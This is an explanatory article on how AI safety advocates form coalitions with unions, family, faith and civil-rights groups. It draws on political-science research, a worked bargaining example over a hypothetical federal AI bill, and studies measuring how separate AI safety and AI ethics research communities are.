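# Coalitions between AI safety advocates and other civic groups, and the people who hold them together

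## What is a coalition, and who takes part in the politics of AI?

A coalition is a group of organisations that coordinate action toward a shared political aim but remain separate. American interest groups often form them, and since 2025 many have formed around artificial intelligence. AI safety advocates, who press for policy mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, have begun to work with unions, churches, parents' groups, civil-rights organisations and populists of both parties. Some of these efforts are joint statements, such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which drew signers from left and right, and others are organisations with paid staff. The partners mostly want different things. A union official who fears layoffs and a researcher who fears human extinction can support the same bill without agreeing on why it matters or what they would give up to pass it.

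### What sets a coalition apart

In *The New Transnational Activism* (2005), the political scientist Sidney Tarrow describes a coalition as an arrangement that lets distinct organisations pool resources to bring about change. He took the definition from Levi and Murphy, whose *Coalitions of Contention* (2006) adds that conflicts among the members must be continually managed. This helps to distinguish a coalition from a joint letter, which needs no management once it has been sent.

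A merger is not a coalition, because the organisations stop being distinct. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of the sociological research, notes that the two big American union federations, the AFL and the CIO, merged only after the AFL had broadened its policy agenda toward that of the CIO. After the merger, neither could leave with its old name and programme, as a coalition partner can. The resulting AFL-CIO is a slightly awkward case, because its member unions still have their own presidents and sign their own contracts. It counts as one member when it joins an outside alliance, but internally it looks much like a coalition.

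Social movements are harder to distinguish from coalitions. All movements contain coalitions, as Tarrow points out, but many coalitions never become movements. *Organizations, coalitions, and movements* (Diani and Bison, 2004) reserves the word "movement" for dense informal networks whose members share an identity, and treats alliances for specific goals without much of that bond as coalitions. Tarrow retells an interview from a 2002 gathering of activists in Florence that illustrates the coalition attitude. One person may have a photo of Stalin over the bed and another a photo of Jesus, the activist said, but it hardly matters if both believe in boycotting Nestlé. Another participant spoke of getting to know people there and becoming a community, which is roughly how a coalition turns into a movement.

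The AI alliances seem so far to bring together people who agree on little else. Humans First, an advocacy group that launched in early 2026, has one director for the left and another for conservatives. Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, reported that the left director, Alexander McCoy, told a New York town hall he had made "weird bedfellows" in this fight, including people with whom he agrees on practically nothing else.

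### From a signature to a shared budget

Alliances differ greatly in what they require of their members. The least demanding form is a jointly signed letter. In late April 2026, 40 organisations sent Congress a letter asking it to put workers at the centre of any federal AI law. The signatories listed in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) include the Service Employees International Union, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Writers Guild of America West, a ministry of the United Church of Christ, and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws. Two more organisations signed after the letter had reached Congress, including the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known organisations working on catastrophic risk from AI. The text was already final when it signed, and covers discrimination, surveillance,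 privacy and livelihoods, but not catastrophic risk.

Signing such a letter takes little effort and commits the signer to little, but it can still be worthwhile. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar notes in *Power to the Partners* (2025) that some groups join alliances to show publicly whose side they are on. The letter on its own only just qualifies as coalition work, and it qualifies because four lead organisations had to agree on a text and collect the names.

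Lobbying together takes more work, because the partners have to agree on a demand, divide the tasks and commit staff time to them. Dwidar gives the example of the Coalition Against Religious Discrimination, a changing set of organisations that worked together on a dozen initiatives from the late 1990s onward. In AI politics, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has gathered union presidents to press Congress for a moratorium on new data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run.

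In the closest coalitions, the partners share staff and money. About 40 organisations formed Kansans for Constitutional Freedom, which spent more than six million dollars to defeat an anti-abortion amendment in 2022. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative-leaning group that works on AI and children, has its own chief executive and expected to spend at least eight figures in its launch year, according to Fox News. Its policy council includes people from the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Such an alliance is almost a new organisation, so the partners worry about their autonomy, and they still have to show their own donors and members what they achieved.

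Tarrow sorts coalitions on two separate scales, commitment and duration. An alliance may be intense and brief, like the one that disrupted the 1999 trade summit in Seattle, or loose and long-lived, like the European federations of environmental groups. The international campaign against landmines was intense and lasted for years. He thinks coalitions like this, with one concrete issue and very little bureaucracy, are among the most fruitful. His cases are transnational, but he sees no inherent difference in how domestic coalitions work.

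### Which beliefs people will bargain over

If partners disagree about so much, it would help to know where they can compromise. The best-developed account comes from the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith built in the 1980s to explain policy fights that last a decade or more. In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Sabatier and Christopher Weible sort participants' beliefs into three levels.

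Deep core beliefs are the most general, and concern human nature, how to rank liberty and equality, and the proper roles of government and markets. People acquire them largely in childhood and almost never give them up. Policy core beliefs apply these convictions to a whole field of policy, such as AI in the United States. They cover how serious the problem is, what causes it, whose welfare counts, and how far the state should override the market. These too are very hard to change. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as a particular programme's rules or budget, or conditions in one locality. Changing them takes less evidence and the agreement of fewer people, so most bargaining is over these beliefs.

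Around Lake Tahoe, for instance, people split over whether to develop land or preserve it, and neither side was going to persuade the other. They might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where the soil washes away. The fight over self-driving vehicles has a similar division. Whether machines should replace drivers at all is a policy core matter for the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. But a legislator could find a deal on which roads require a human safety operator on board, and for how many years.

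Sabatier and Weible define an advocacy coalition as people who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to some real degree. It includes legislators, officials, judges and researchers as well as organisations. Policy brokers stand between rival coalitions and look for workable compromises. A union, a church and an AI safety group would be an unusual coalition by this definition, but the framework also allows for allies who agree on less. In California, commercial and recreational fishers joined to oppose marine protected areas while disagreeing about what had caused the problem, and they formed two camps inside one coalition. An alliance that agrees only on stopping a measure is a blocking coalition. A proposing coalition has the harder task of agreeing on the content of a measure it wants passed.

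Political actors are also moved by interests, not only by beliefs. Sabatier and Weible cite a study of offshore oil leasing in which self-interest mattered more for organisations with an economic motive than for those with an ideological one, and another study in which political actors gave up some policy core beliefs in exchange for party unity and votes. If these findings hold for AI, a union with jobs at stake will bargain differently from a safety group that exists because of a belief about risk.

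A further complication is that AI is new. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, give three signs of a young policy field: an issue that is new or that people have just begun to see differently, no settled policy, and no agreement on which level of government should act. In such a field, they expect beliefs to be fluid and partners to choose each other for reasons other than shared belief, in what earlier writers called "coalitions of convenience". But where an existing field absorbs a new issue, the old alliances should reappear. American AI politics looks like a mixture. Unions have made AI at work part of their long-standing dispute with employers, and they have their usual allies in it. Catastrophic risk has no existing field to join, so the people campaigning on it have had to look for partners they didn't already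 know. Applying the framework to American AI politics is an extrapolation, since Ingold and colleagues studied fracking, food waste and antibiotic resistance in Switzerland.

### The communities and what they are after

The table gives the main communities in American AI politics in rough outline. Real organisations often belong to more than one.

| Community | Some of the groups | What it wants | What it fears |
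|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety advocates | Future of Life Institute, Center for AI Safety, Encode AI | Testing, oversight and limits for the most advanced systems | Loss of human control; misuse that kills on a large scale |
| AI ethics and civil-rights community | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Data & Society, TechTonic Justice | Enforceable rules for systems already in use | Discrimination, surveillance, decisions for which nobody answers |
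| Unions | AFL-CIO, Teamsters, Service Employees International Union | A say over AI at work and a share of the gains | Job loss, constant monitoring, dismissal by software |
| Parents' and family groups | Alliance for a Better Future, Mothers Against Media Addiction | Parental control and safer products for minors | Chatbots that harm or exploit children |
| Faith bodies | United Church of Christ Media Justice Ministry, Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility | Technology that respects human dignity | People treated as replaceable |
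| Performers and writers | Writers Guild of America West, SAG-AFTRA, National Association of Voice Actors | Consent and pay for the use of their work, voices and faces | Replacement by imitations of themselves |
| Local opponents of data centres | Mostly neighbourhood and county groups | A pause or a veto on construction | Power bills, water use, noise |
| Industry groups | AI companies, their investors, allied think tanks | Light rules, the same in every state | Conflicting state laws and slower growth |

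Safety advocates have a history of mutual suspicion with the AI ethics community, which works on bias, surveillance, labour harm and accountability in systems now in use. Some critics regard talk of extinction as a smokescreen for the largest AI companies, but the Center for AI Safety disputes this. Religious groups on both sides of the usual party divide take part. The church ministry in the table signed the workers' letter with the unions, while the Family Policy Alliance, a conservative Christian organisation, sits on the policy council of the Alliance for a Better Future. The Alliance for a Better Future launched its campaign with a video of parents telling Congress about children who came to harm after talking to chatbots, some of them driven toward suicide. Writers and performers made AI a sticking point in the 2023 Hollywood strikes. Most of them have unions, so they often act as part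 of organised labour.

Unions were especially vocal about AI in April 2026. Early that month, *Punching In* (Weykamp, 2026) quoted the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, on her members' demands: no surveillance in the bathroom, no taking of workers' data without consent, and no firing by app. On 16 April, Shuler and other union presidents joined Bernie Sanders to denounce "AI oligarchs" (Axios, *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*). Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers compared the promises made for AI to those made for NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that many workers blame for the loss of factory jobs (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). On 28 April, Shuler, whose federation has 65 unions and nearly 15 million workers, called AI the "single biggest threat to working people" at the National Press Club (Broadband Breakfast, *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single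 Biggest Threat to Working People'*, 2026). She also said that labour would make limits on AI an issue in the midterm elections (Ryan, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*, 2026).

The unions' demands are more moderate than their rhetoric and stop short of a ban. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out principles for using technology to make work better and safer, with workers consulted from the research stage through to collective bargaining. A California bill backed by the state's union federation would have stopped employers from relying mainly on software to fire or discipline people. At the April event, the teachers' leader Randi Weingarten asked for assurance that "the human being is in charge of society", rather than a robot or a chatbot. A safety advocate could use the same words to mean something quite different.

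Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation gave industry's reply in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*. He said that progress has often come from technologies that replace workers, and that limits on AI would slow wage and economic growth. He said Congress should instead do more for people who lose their jobs. Much of the industry has also sought preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. The groups behind the workers' letter want federal law to set minimum standards that states may add to.

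Money for this fight often moves through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Spitfire News reported that AI companies were spending millions to stop Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in Manhattan who wants to regulate the largest of them. Passing a bill may not settle much when its opponents can keep fighting for so long. The other communities need durable reform, which keeps its legal force, budget and practical effect after its first supporters have moved on.

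### Age checks, and who has to prove what

Family groups and privacy advocates both distrust large technology companies, but they want opposite things on age verification. Humans First has backed Florida Governor Ron DeSantis's proposed AI Bill of Rights, which would bar children from holding accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's consent. To enforce such a rule, companies need to know which users are children, so adults may also have to prove their age, often by uploading a government ID. Hackers have already broken into one store of such documents, in a breach that affected tens of thousands of people.

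At the group's New York town hall, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them, but the organisers barely mentioned the Florida bill. When the reporter later asked Joe Allen, an organiser who came from Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast, about the backlash against age checks, he dismissed it with an expletive. Spitfire News firmly opposes age-check laws, so it is not a neutral source, but the conflict of interest it describes is real.

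How far the two sides could bargain depends on what the privacy side objects to. If it objects to companies accumulating identity documents, the dispute concerns a secondary belief, and a bill could change how companies check ages or forbid them to keep the documents. Some of the opposition is more fundamental, and rules about storing documents wouldn't address it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, has strongly hinted that she wants the law to limit what children can read about LGBTQ people. Critics on the left point out that officials like her allies would enforce the law, whichever party's votes had passed it.

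## Why do groups that disagree join forces, and what drives them apart?

A privacy group and a conservative family group can distrust the same technology company and still disagree about what children should be free to read. Whether they work together depends on what each would gain or lose by joining forces instead of working alone. The political scientist Marie Hojnacki tested this idea on American interest groups in *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (1997). She interviewed the groups' representatives and ran a probit analysis, which estimates how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no choice.

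The benefits of joining looked substantial when a group saw strong organised opposition, when it spoke for a cause more than for a material interest, or when the alliance already had a member that others thought pivotal to success. The costs tended to outweigh the benefits when a group cared about only a narrow part of the issue, or when its potential allies seemed to have little to offer. Hojnacki also counts a group's concern for its distinct identity among the costs. Donors have little reason to fund an organisation that only ever signs other groups' letters.

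### Threats, money and acquaintances

Suzanne Staggenborg (1986), in *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement*, used organisations' documents and interviews with activists to trace when pro-choice groups cooperated and when they stopped. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* lists family planning advocates, civil liberties groups, doctors, lawyers, ministers and feminists in the early movement. They came together when they faced a threat, such as cuts to Medicaid funding for abortions, and when they saw an opportunity, as states loosened their abortion laws.

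Staggenborg's explanation of why coalitions form and split is partly about money. As Van Dyke and Amos summarise it, supporters give more when victory or defeat seems near, so organisations compete less for funds and can spare some for joint work. When the emergency passes, each organisation has to look after its own members and budget again, and the disagreements it had put aside return. The groups she studied all wanted abortion to be legal, so her findings are a better guide to how allies within one movement behave than to whether a church and a truckers' union can work together.

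The review by Van Dyke and Amos, which covers studies of movements from environmentalism to the racist right, identifies five factors that affect whether coalitions form: social ties, organisational structure, ideology and identity, the political environment, and resources. A group that lacks a resource has a reason to look for a partner who has it. In Los Angeles, for instance, Korean immigrants brought money to an alliance and African Americans brought organising experience. But meetings and joint events take staff time, so coalitions are more common when money is plentiful. *Mechanisms of Coalition Formation* (2023), which covers the abortion rights movement before *Roe v. Wade*, makes a related argument that an organisation moving into a new political arena turns to another organisation for the particular resources it lacks there. AI safety groups seem to fit this description, since many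 know the technology well but have few members in any legislator's district.

People also tend to ally with people they know. When American organisations formed Win Without War to oppose the war in Iraq, past collaborations and the connections of five activists explained which ones joined. Feminist groups in Berlin, by contrast, never joined a strike by day care workers, in part because nobody inside them could make the strikers' case. A survey of environmental leaders, *Coalition work among environmental groups*, found more coalition work in groups whose professional leaders had ties to other organisations. This is a correlation, and the causation may partly run the other way, because leaders also meet through coalition work.

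### How much agreement is enough?

Researchers disagree about how compatible the partners' beliefs must be. Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke compared a wide range of published case studies and concluded that a coalition needs either aligned ideologies or a threat to the groups' goals. According to Whittier's summary in *Rethinking Coalitions*, even a threat did not produce coalitions between groups with very different ideologies.

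In the American clean food movement of the late nineteenth century, groups with different motives took part in many of the same campaigns. The Farmers' Alliance opposed adulterated food because it feared eastern big business. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union thought impure food gave people a taste for alcohol, and the National Consumers' League saw protecting the household as women's work. The sociologist Jeffrey Haydu argues that these different interpretations made the coalition broader. Van Dyke and Amos explain the conflicting findings on whether allies need a shared ideology by the type of alliance, since groups that meet every week need to share more than groups that cooperate now and then. A Public Welfare Foundation report on coalition formation (2025) takes the same view, but also cites research in which coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology,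 so a partner with a different ideology may be admitted on worse terms.

Feminists and religious conservatives both wanted to eliminate pornography in the 1980s, and their campaign against it is the usual example of an alliance across an ideological divide. Whittier examined congressional hearings, court briefs and activists' papers, and found that the two sides cooperated much less than critics had alleged. They ran no joint organisation and took no collective action together. Their leaders had some covert contact over an Indianapolis ordinance that treated pornography as a violation of women's civil rights, and conservatives borrowed some feminist language about harm to women. After the courts struck the ordinance down, conservatives returned to obscenity and zoning law, which the feminists opposed. Of the forty briefs that non-governmental parties filed in the eight Supreme Court cases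 on pornography between 1981 and 1991, eleven came from religious conservative organisations and none from anti-pornography feminists.

She calls such groups collaborative adversaries, because they share one goal while opposing each other's wider aims. The arrangement is unstable because each side loses standing among its own allies. The results also tend to favour whichever side has more friends in government, which under Ronald Reagan meant the conservatives. Some of the left-right efforts on AI may resemble this more than an ordinary coalition. There is little research on this kind of partnership, though. Van Dyke and Amos found surprisingly few studies of right-wing coalitions, and scholars mostly write about alliances that got far enough to leave records.

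### What pulls partners apart

Alliances often end because the conditions that produced them change. Many Democrats in the antiwar movement had seen Republican leadership as the problem, so they left once their party won the White House, and the coalition dissolved. An issue can also become more important than it was when the alliance formed. Feminists for Life worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and against domestic violence at a time when feminist organisations seldom discussed abortion. After *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central feminist issue, the group had trouble finding partners.

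Unequal wealth can also strain a coalition, because a rich partner may try to control it or the others may suspect that partner of trying. The Ogoni people of Nigeria wanted autonomy and indigenous rights above all, but they emphasised pollution to win over Greenpeace and the Sierra Club. Van Dyke and Amos cite the case to show that outside help can have drawbacks. Well-funded AI safety organisations could unintentionally put smaller partners in a similar position.

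People in a bitter dispute also tend to see their opponents as more hostile and more powerful than they are, which Paul Sabatier, Susan Hunter and Susan McLaughlin named the "devil shift" in 1987. They tested it at Lake Tahoe by comparing how people involved in environmental policy judged their opponents with how the rest of the policy community judged those same opponents. Sabatier and Weible later traced it to people remembering defeats better than victories.

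The devil shift can hold an alliance together, because people overlook their allies' faults more easily when they fear a shared opponent. It also makes compromise with that opponent harder, and it can keep potential allies apart if they have spent years on opposite sides. For example, an AI ethics researcher who believes safety advocates are fronts for the industry is unlikely to trust them with a draft bill.

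### Agreeing on the rule and leaving out the reasons

The clean food campaigners worked together without agreeing on why bad food mattered. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a theory of how this works in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). He describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept a result and a modest reason for it without agreeing on the underlying principles. For example, people may support the same statute protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, because they value stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

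Such agreements take several forms. People may accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as when people who all think murder is wrong disagree about abortion. Or they may accept a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination, but disagree about both the theory behind it and cases such as affirmative action. Sunstein is most interested in agreement on a particular outcome and a low-level rule that accounts for it. For example, two people can accept a 60 mph speed limit and its application to a certain driver without having much of a theory of punishment.

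In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to the split between AI scholars who worry about present harms and those who worry about more advanced systems later. They proposed that the two camps cooperate where the disagreement is intractable and the practical need is urgent. Possible areas included norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, policies against AI-enabled disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. For example, one scholar may worry that criminals will use published research to exploit vulnerable people, and another may worry about the long-term danger of developing advanced AI in the open, but both can support more caution about what researchers release.

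The proposal cites historical cases as evidence that unity helps. Experts who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited those systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in the early 2000s and, according to the proposal, missed a chance to shape policy. These cases are brief illustrations, so they don't show how often cooperation works. The proposal also concerned scholars, who have no members to answer to or contracts to negotiate.

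The main objection is that such an agreement only postpones the dispute until someone has to interpret the rule. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that legal interpretation needs deeper justification than Sunstein's approach supplies. A law might require AI companies to take "reasonable" precautions against "serious harm". When a regulator asks whether serious harm includes biased hiring software, the partners need the theory they left out of their agreement. Sunstein recognized this problem, at least in agreements on broad principles. Legislators have often created regulatory agencies by agreeing on words such as "feasible" or "a margin of safety", which leaves people who were not parties to the agreement to decide what the words mean.

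The law professor Michael Dorf (2013) defends Sunstein in *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror*. He points out that Sunstein was arguing that people often can't agree on a thick justification, so he never had to show that thin ones are better. If people are no more likely to agree about the nature of truth than about same-sex marriage, it makes little sense to ask them to settle the nature of truth first.

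Dorf's defence holds, but a coalition can choose how much to leave open. Stix and Maas warn against stopping at vague principles, such as a call for responsible AI development, which hide the disagreement without producing a policy. A bill that names the test, the deadline and the enforcing agency leaves less to interpret. Stix and Maas also warn that partners may not know which future question will break their agreement, and that settling early on one policy may cut short a conversation that would have led them to a better one.

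### Blocking, proposing, and a bill with three parts

A coalition formed to block a bill mostly avoids the problem of interpretation, because its members agree that the bill should fail and no agency has to interpret a failed bill. A coalition proposing a bill has to choose a text, decide which of its members' wishes to drop, and accept a regulator's interpretation of the rest. But opponents can break up a blocking coalition by offering some of its members part of what they want.

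Suppose Congress is considering three provisions: independent audits of the most advanced AI systems, protections for children who use chatbots, and preemption of state AI laws. The table gives invented scores for each group. Zero represents the outcome in which nothing passes and the states keep their laws.

| What passes | Safety group | Parents' group | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | +6 | +1 | +1 |
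| Child protection alone | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| Preemption alone | −3 | −5 | −6 |
| Preemption and audits | +3 | −4 | −5 |
| All three | +4 | +2 | −4 |
| Audits and child protection | +7 | +7 | +2 |

All three groups oppose preemption alone, so they form a blocking coalition. They would all like audits and child protection without preemption, but industry has no reason to support that. Industry offers the safety group preemption with audits. The safety group gains 3 points by accepting, while its partners lose 4 and 5. If industry then adds child protection, the parents' group also gains, and only the union loses. American advocates have argued over a real trade of this kind.

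The safety group may still refuse if it expects to need its partners again. Suppose the alliance is worth 1 point a year to the group, and each year there is an 80 per cent chance that it will still be useful the year after. Its future value is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, or 4 points in total. Leaving would gain the group 3 points and lose it 4, so it stays. If the yearly chance is only 60 per cent, the alliance's future value is 1.5 points and the group leaves. The break-even chance is 75 per cent.

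The offer with all three provisions is harder to resist. This calculation assumes that each partner supplies half of the alliance's value to the safety group, and that the 80 per cent chance still applies. If the safety group and the parents both accept, the safety group loses only the union, a loss of 2 points against a gain of 4. If the parents stay with the union, the safety group loses both partners, and the loss of 4 points cancels the gain. Each departure reduces what the next group would lose by leaving, so the union has good reason to start by persuading the parents to stay.

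These sums assume that the coalition will block preemption if it stays together. If there is an even chance that preemption passes anyway, staying is worth −1.5 to the safety group, and taking the audits leaves it 4.5 points better off, more than the 4 points the alliance is worth. The devil shift can distort this choice. A group that exaggerates industry's power will think the fight is lost and settle for too little. One that exaggerates industry's malice may refuse a good offer, because if it sees only an even chance that the audits will ever be real, it values them at 3 points instead of 6, and the gain from the deal disappears.

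Reputation can hold a coalition together even when its members have no long history, because other groups notice who leaves. In *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances*, Hojnacki argues that a reputation as a good advocate gives a group a reason to do its share, provided that allies can easily see what it contributed. A private concession in a senator's office is hard for them to see. Groups' priorities can also change, because partners who work together sometimes come to care about each other's issues.

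### The Keystone XL pipeline

The United Steelworkers, an American union, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, founded the BlueGreen Alliance in 2006 to campaign for jobs in clean industry. Other unions joined, including the Laborers' International Union. Meanwhile, TransCanada proposed Keystone XL, a pipeline to carry oil from the Alberta tar sands toward refineries on the Gulf Coast. Environmental groups made stopping it a priority, but the Laborers wanted it built because their members would do much of the work.

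In January 2012 President Obama refused the permit, and several unions in the alliance joined environmental groups in supporting the decision. The Laborers' union left the alliance within days. Its president, Terry O'Sullivan, accused the other unions of siding with "job killers".

Unequal gains from the pipeline explain much of the split in the alliance. The State Department later estimated that the pipeline would need about 3,900 workers for a year of construction and about 50 people to run it. Nearly all the jobs were temporary and would go to a few building trades. For the Laborers' union the gain was large and immediate, while the clean-energy work that the alliance promised was distant. Unions in other industries had little to gain from the pipeline, so they gave up little by staying loyal to the alliance. The permit decision also left little room for a deal that gave each side something,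 since the president could only grant or refuse it.

The case fits less well with the idea that groups split over beliefs, because unions ended up on both sides despite their shared belief in unions. The Steelworkers and others stayed, so the alliance survived. A smaller body, the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, did collapse after ten years, but more gradually. Van Dyke and Amos report that the sociologist Brian Obach attributed this to a decline in the unions' staff support and other resources, along with ideological differences and poor communication.

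### Bootleggers and Baptists

Some alliances survive because one partner profits from them. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described the pattern in his 1983 article "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists support laws that close liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers like the same laws because they can sell illegal liquor without competition for a day. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers can quietly contribute money, without the two groups ever needing to meet.

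A commercial partner in a coalition can change what a law does, as Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler showed in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Environmentalists wanted less sulphur in the air, and eastern mining interests wanted to keep selling their high-sulphur coal. The rules that followed the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments in effect required new power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. Western coal lost much of its advantage, and utilities faced billions of dollars in extra costs. A simple limit on emissions would have let each plant find the cheapest way to comply.

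In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's label to AI. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and the heads of large AI companies who want regulation as the bootleggers. He has a point, because a giant company can easily afford an audit that costs a few million dollars, while the same audit may put a small competitor out of business. But Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so he has a commercial interest in light regulation. And a rule is not necessarily bad because somebody profits from it. A safety group can check which parts of a bill are needed for the bill's stated purpose. If a bill demands the same audit from a five-person start-up as from a company with the most powerful models, the group should find out who asked for that clause.

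## How insular is the AI safety community, and what does that cost?

Advocates need contacts in other camps to find out who asked for a clause in a bill, and critics say that AI safety advocates have too few. They call the community insular, meaning that it tends to recruit, fund, cite and consult mostly its own members. Some insiders agree. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 experts in the field named many different mistakes that their movement had made, without reaching a consensus. Their main complaints included "being too insular", according to Celia Ford's essay in Transformer, *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Seventeen people's opinions of their colleagues are weak evidence, but several researchers have since tried to measure insularity.

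### Who writes papers with whom

The largest measurement of insularity concerns academic research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Papers with terms from only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the other 9.5 per cent counted as mixed. They labelled authors in the same way and mapped who had written papers together, including only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

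Of the co-authorship links, 83.1 per cent joined two people from the same camp, a measure of homophily, or people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. The two camps are of similar size, so if people chose co-authors at random the figure would be near 50 per cent. Among links involving safety researchers, 73.5 per cent stayed within safety, and among those involving ethics researchers, 68.2 per cent stayed within ethics. Both shares are lower than the overall figure because each link between the camps is counted once for safety and once for ethics, but only once in the total.

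That sum has no category for authors with mixed records, who make up 51 per cent of the network. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left them out or assigned each to a side. The headline figure therefore describes how specialists behave, and may be a poor guide to the half of the field with some experience of both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors appeared on 88.1 per cent of them. The study's best-known claim, taken from its abstract, is that 5 per cent of papers carry more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics, but the results concern authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. The concentration is therefore not evidence that the two fields depend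 unusually heavily on a few brokers, because a few prolific people connect most of this network whichever two groups one chooses.

Removing those people does make the camps more separate, with homophily rising to 90.7 per cent without the 400 best-connected authors. Roytburg and Miller also write that bridging collapses much faster than in their random comparisons, but their numbers don't show this. With 200 authors removed, the top 5 per cent still carried 50.8 per cent of the chains, compared with 47.5 per cent when labels were shuffled and 18.3 per cent when links were rewired at random.

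Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other, fewer than the 21.5 per cent that random labels would produce. Pairs of ethics researchers are even less connected, at 15 per cent, while the figure for pairs of safety researchers is 23.6 per cent. This complicates the picture of two closed camps, because safety looks like a compact community but ethics looks more like several small ones.

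The labels are crude, too. "AI governance" and "AI regulation" are on the ethics list, so a paper about regulating systems that might kill millions could count as ethics. "Explainability" is on the safety list, though many engineers who work on it have no interest in extinction risk. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords identified 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but also flagged many unrelated ones. The language model removed these, but the division into safety and ethics still depends on counting words. Co-authorship also misses other kinds of contact, such as reading each other's work. The study omits preprints, and it covers lobbyists and organisers only if they publish at conferences.

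### Two literatures that rarely discuss each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analyzed the content of papers rather than their authorship. It covered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 from safety research, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

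Some 95.4 per cent of the papers with full text were classified as disengagement. Only 59 did what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, setting out the disagreements honestly while looking for work the two sides can share. Another 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without connecting them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Such attacks were rare in both fields, but over four times as common in ethics papers (1.48 per cent) as in safety papers (0.34 per cent).

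The 95.4 per cent figure is weaker evidence of insularity than it looks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't show whether anyone refused. A paper on how hackers plant backdoors in a model counts as disengaged if it never mentions discrimination, even though discrimination may be irrelevant to its topic. The scoring also depended on judgement. The researchers and the model used for scoring agreed only moderately at first, and agreement became substantial after the researchers read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores.

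Their distinction between three meanings of "bridging" is more useful for coalition work. Bridging communities means creating personal and institutional ties, for example through joint doctoral programmes. Bridging worldviews means reconciling moral and political outlooks, such as a longtermist's concern for distant generations and a critic's concern for people whom an algorithm mistreats today. Bridging problems means finding a question that both sides need to answer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh test only for shared problems and find several, including weak benchmarks, opaque models and poor governance. They doubt that the other two kinds are always possible or even desirable, because separate communities can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would weaken.

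Even the papers that bridge the two fields cover a narrow range of topics, and focus much more on values than on engineering. About 30 per cent of them deal with moral reasoning, often the question of whose values a system should follow, compared with 10 per cent of disengaged papers. None deals with robustness against attack, a topic in a fifth of the disengaged papers.

### What a closed circle can miss

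Insularity could deprive the safety community of information, legitimacy, allies, and independence from a few funders and go-betweens. Most of the measurements concern the loss of information. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups. An engineer who never talks to a fairness researcher could use such a method without noticing the added bias.

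In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers worked across disciplines less often and tended to value research with human subjects less. Most participants came through a conference created to bring safety and ethics together, so the gap in the wider field may be larger. Bo and colleagues cite explainable AI as a warning. Researchers in that field built tools on the assumption that people make better decisions when a model's output comes with an explanation, but later experiments with people showed that explanations can make users rely on a model too much.

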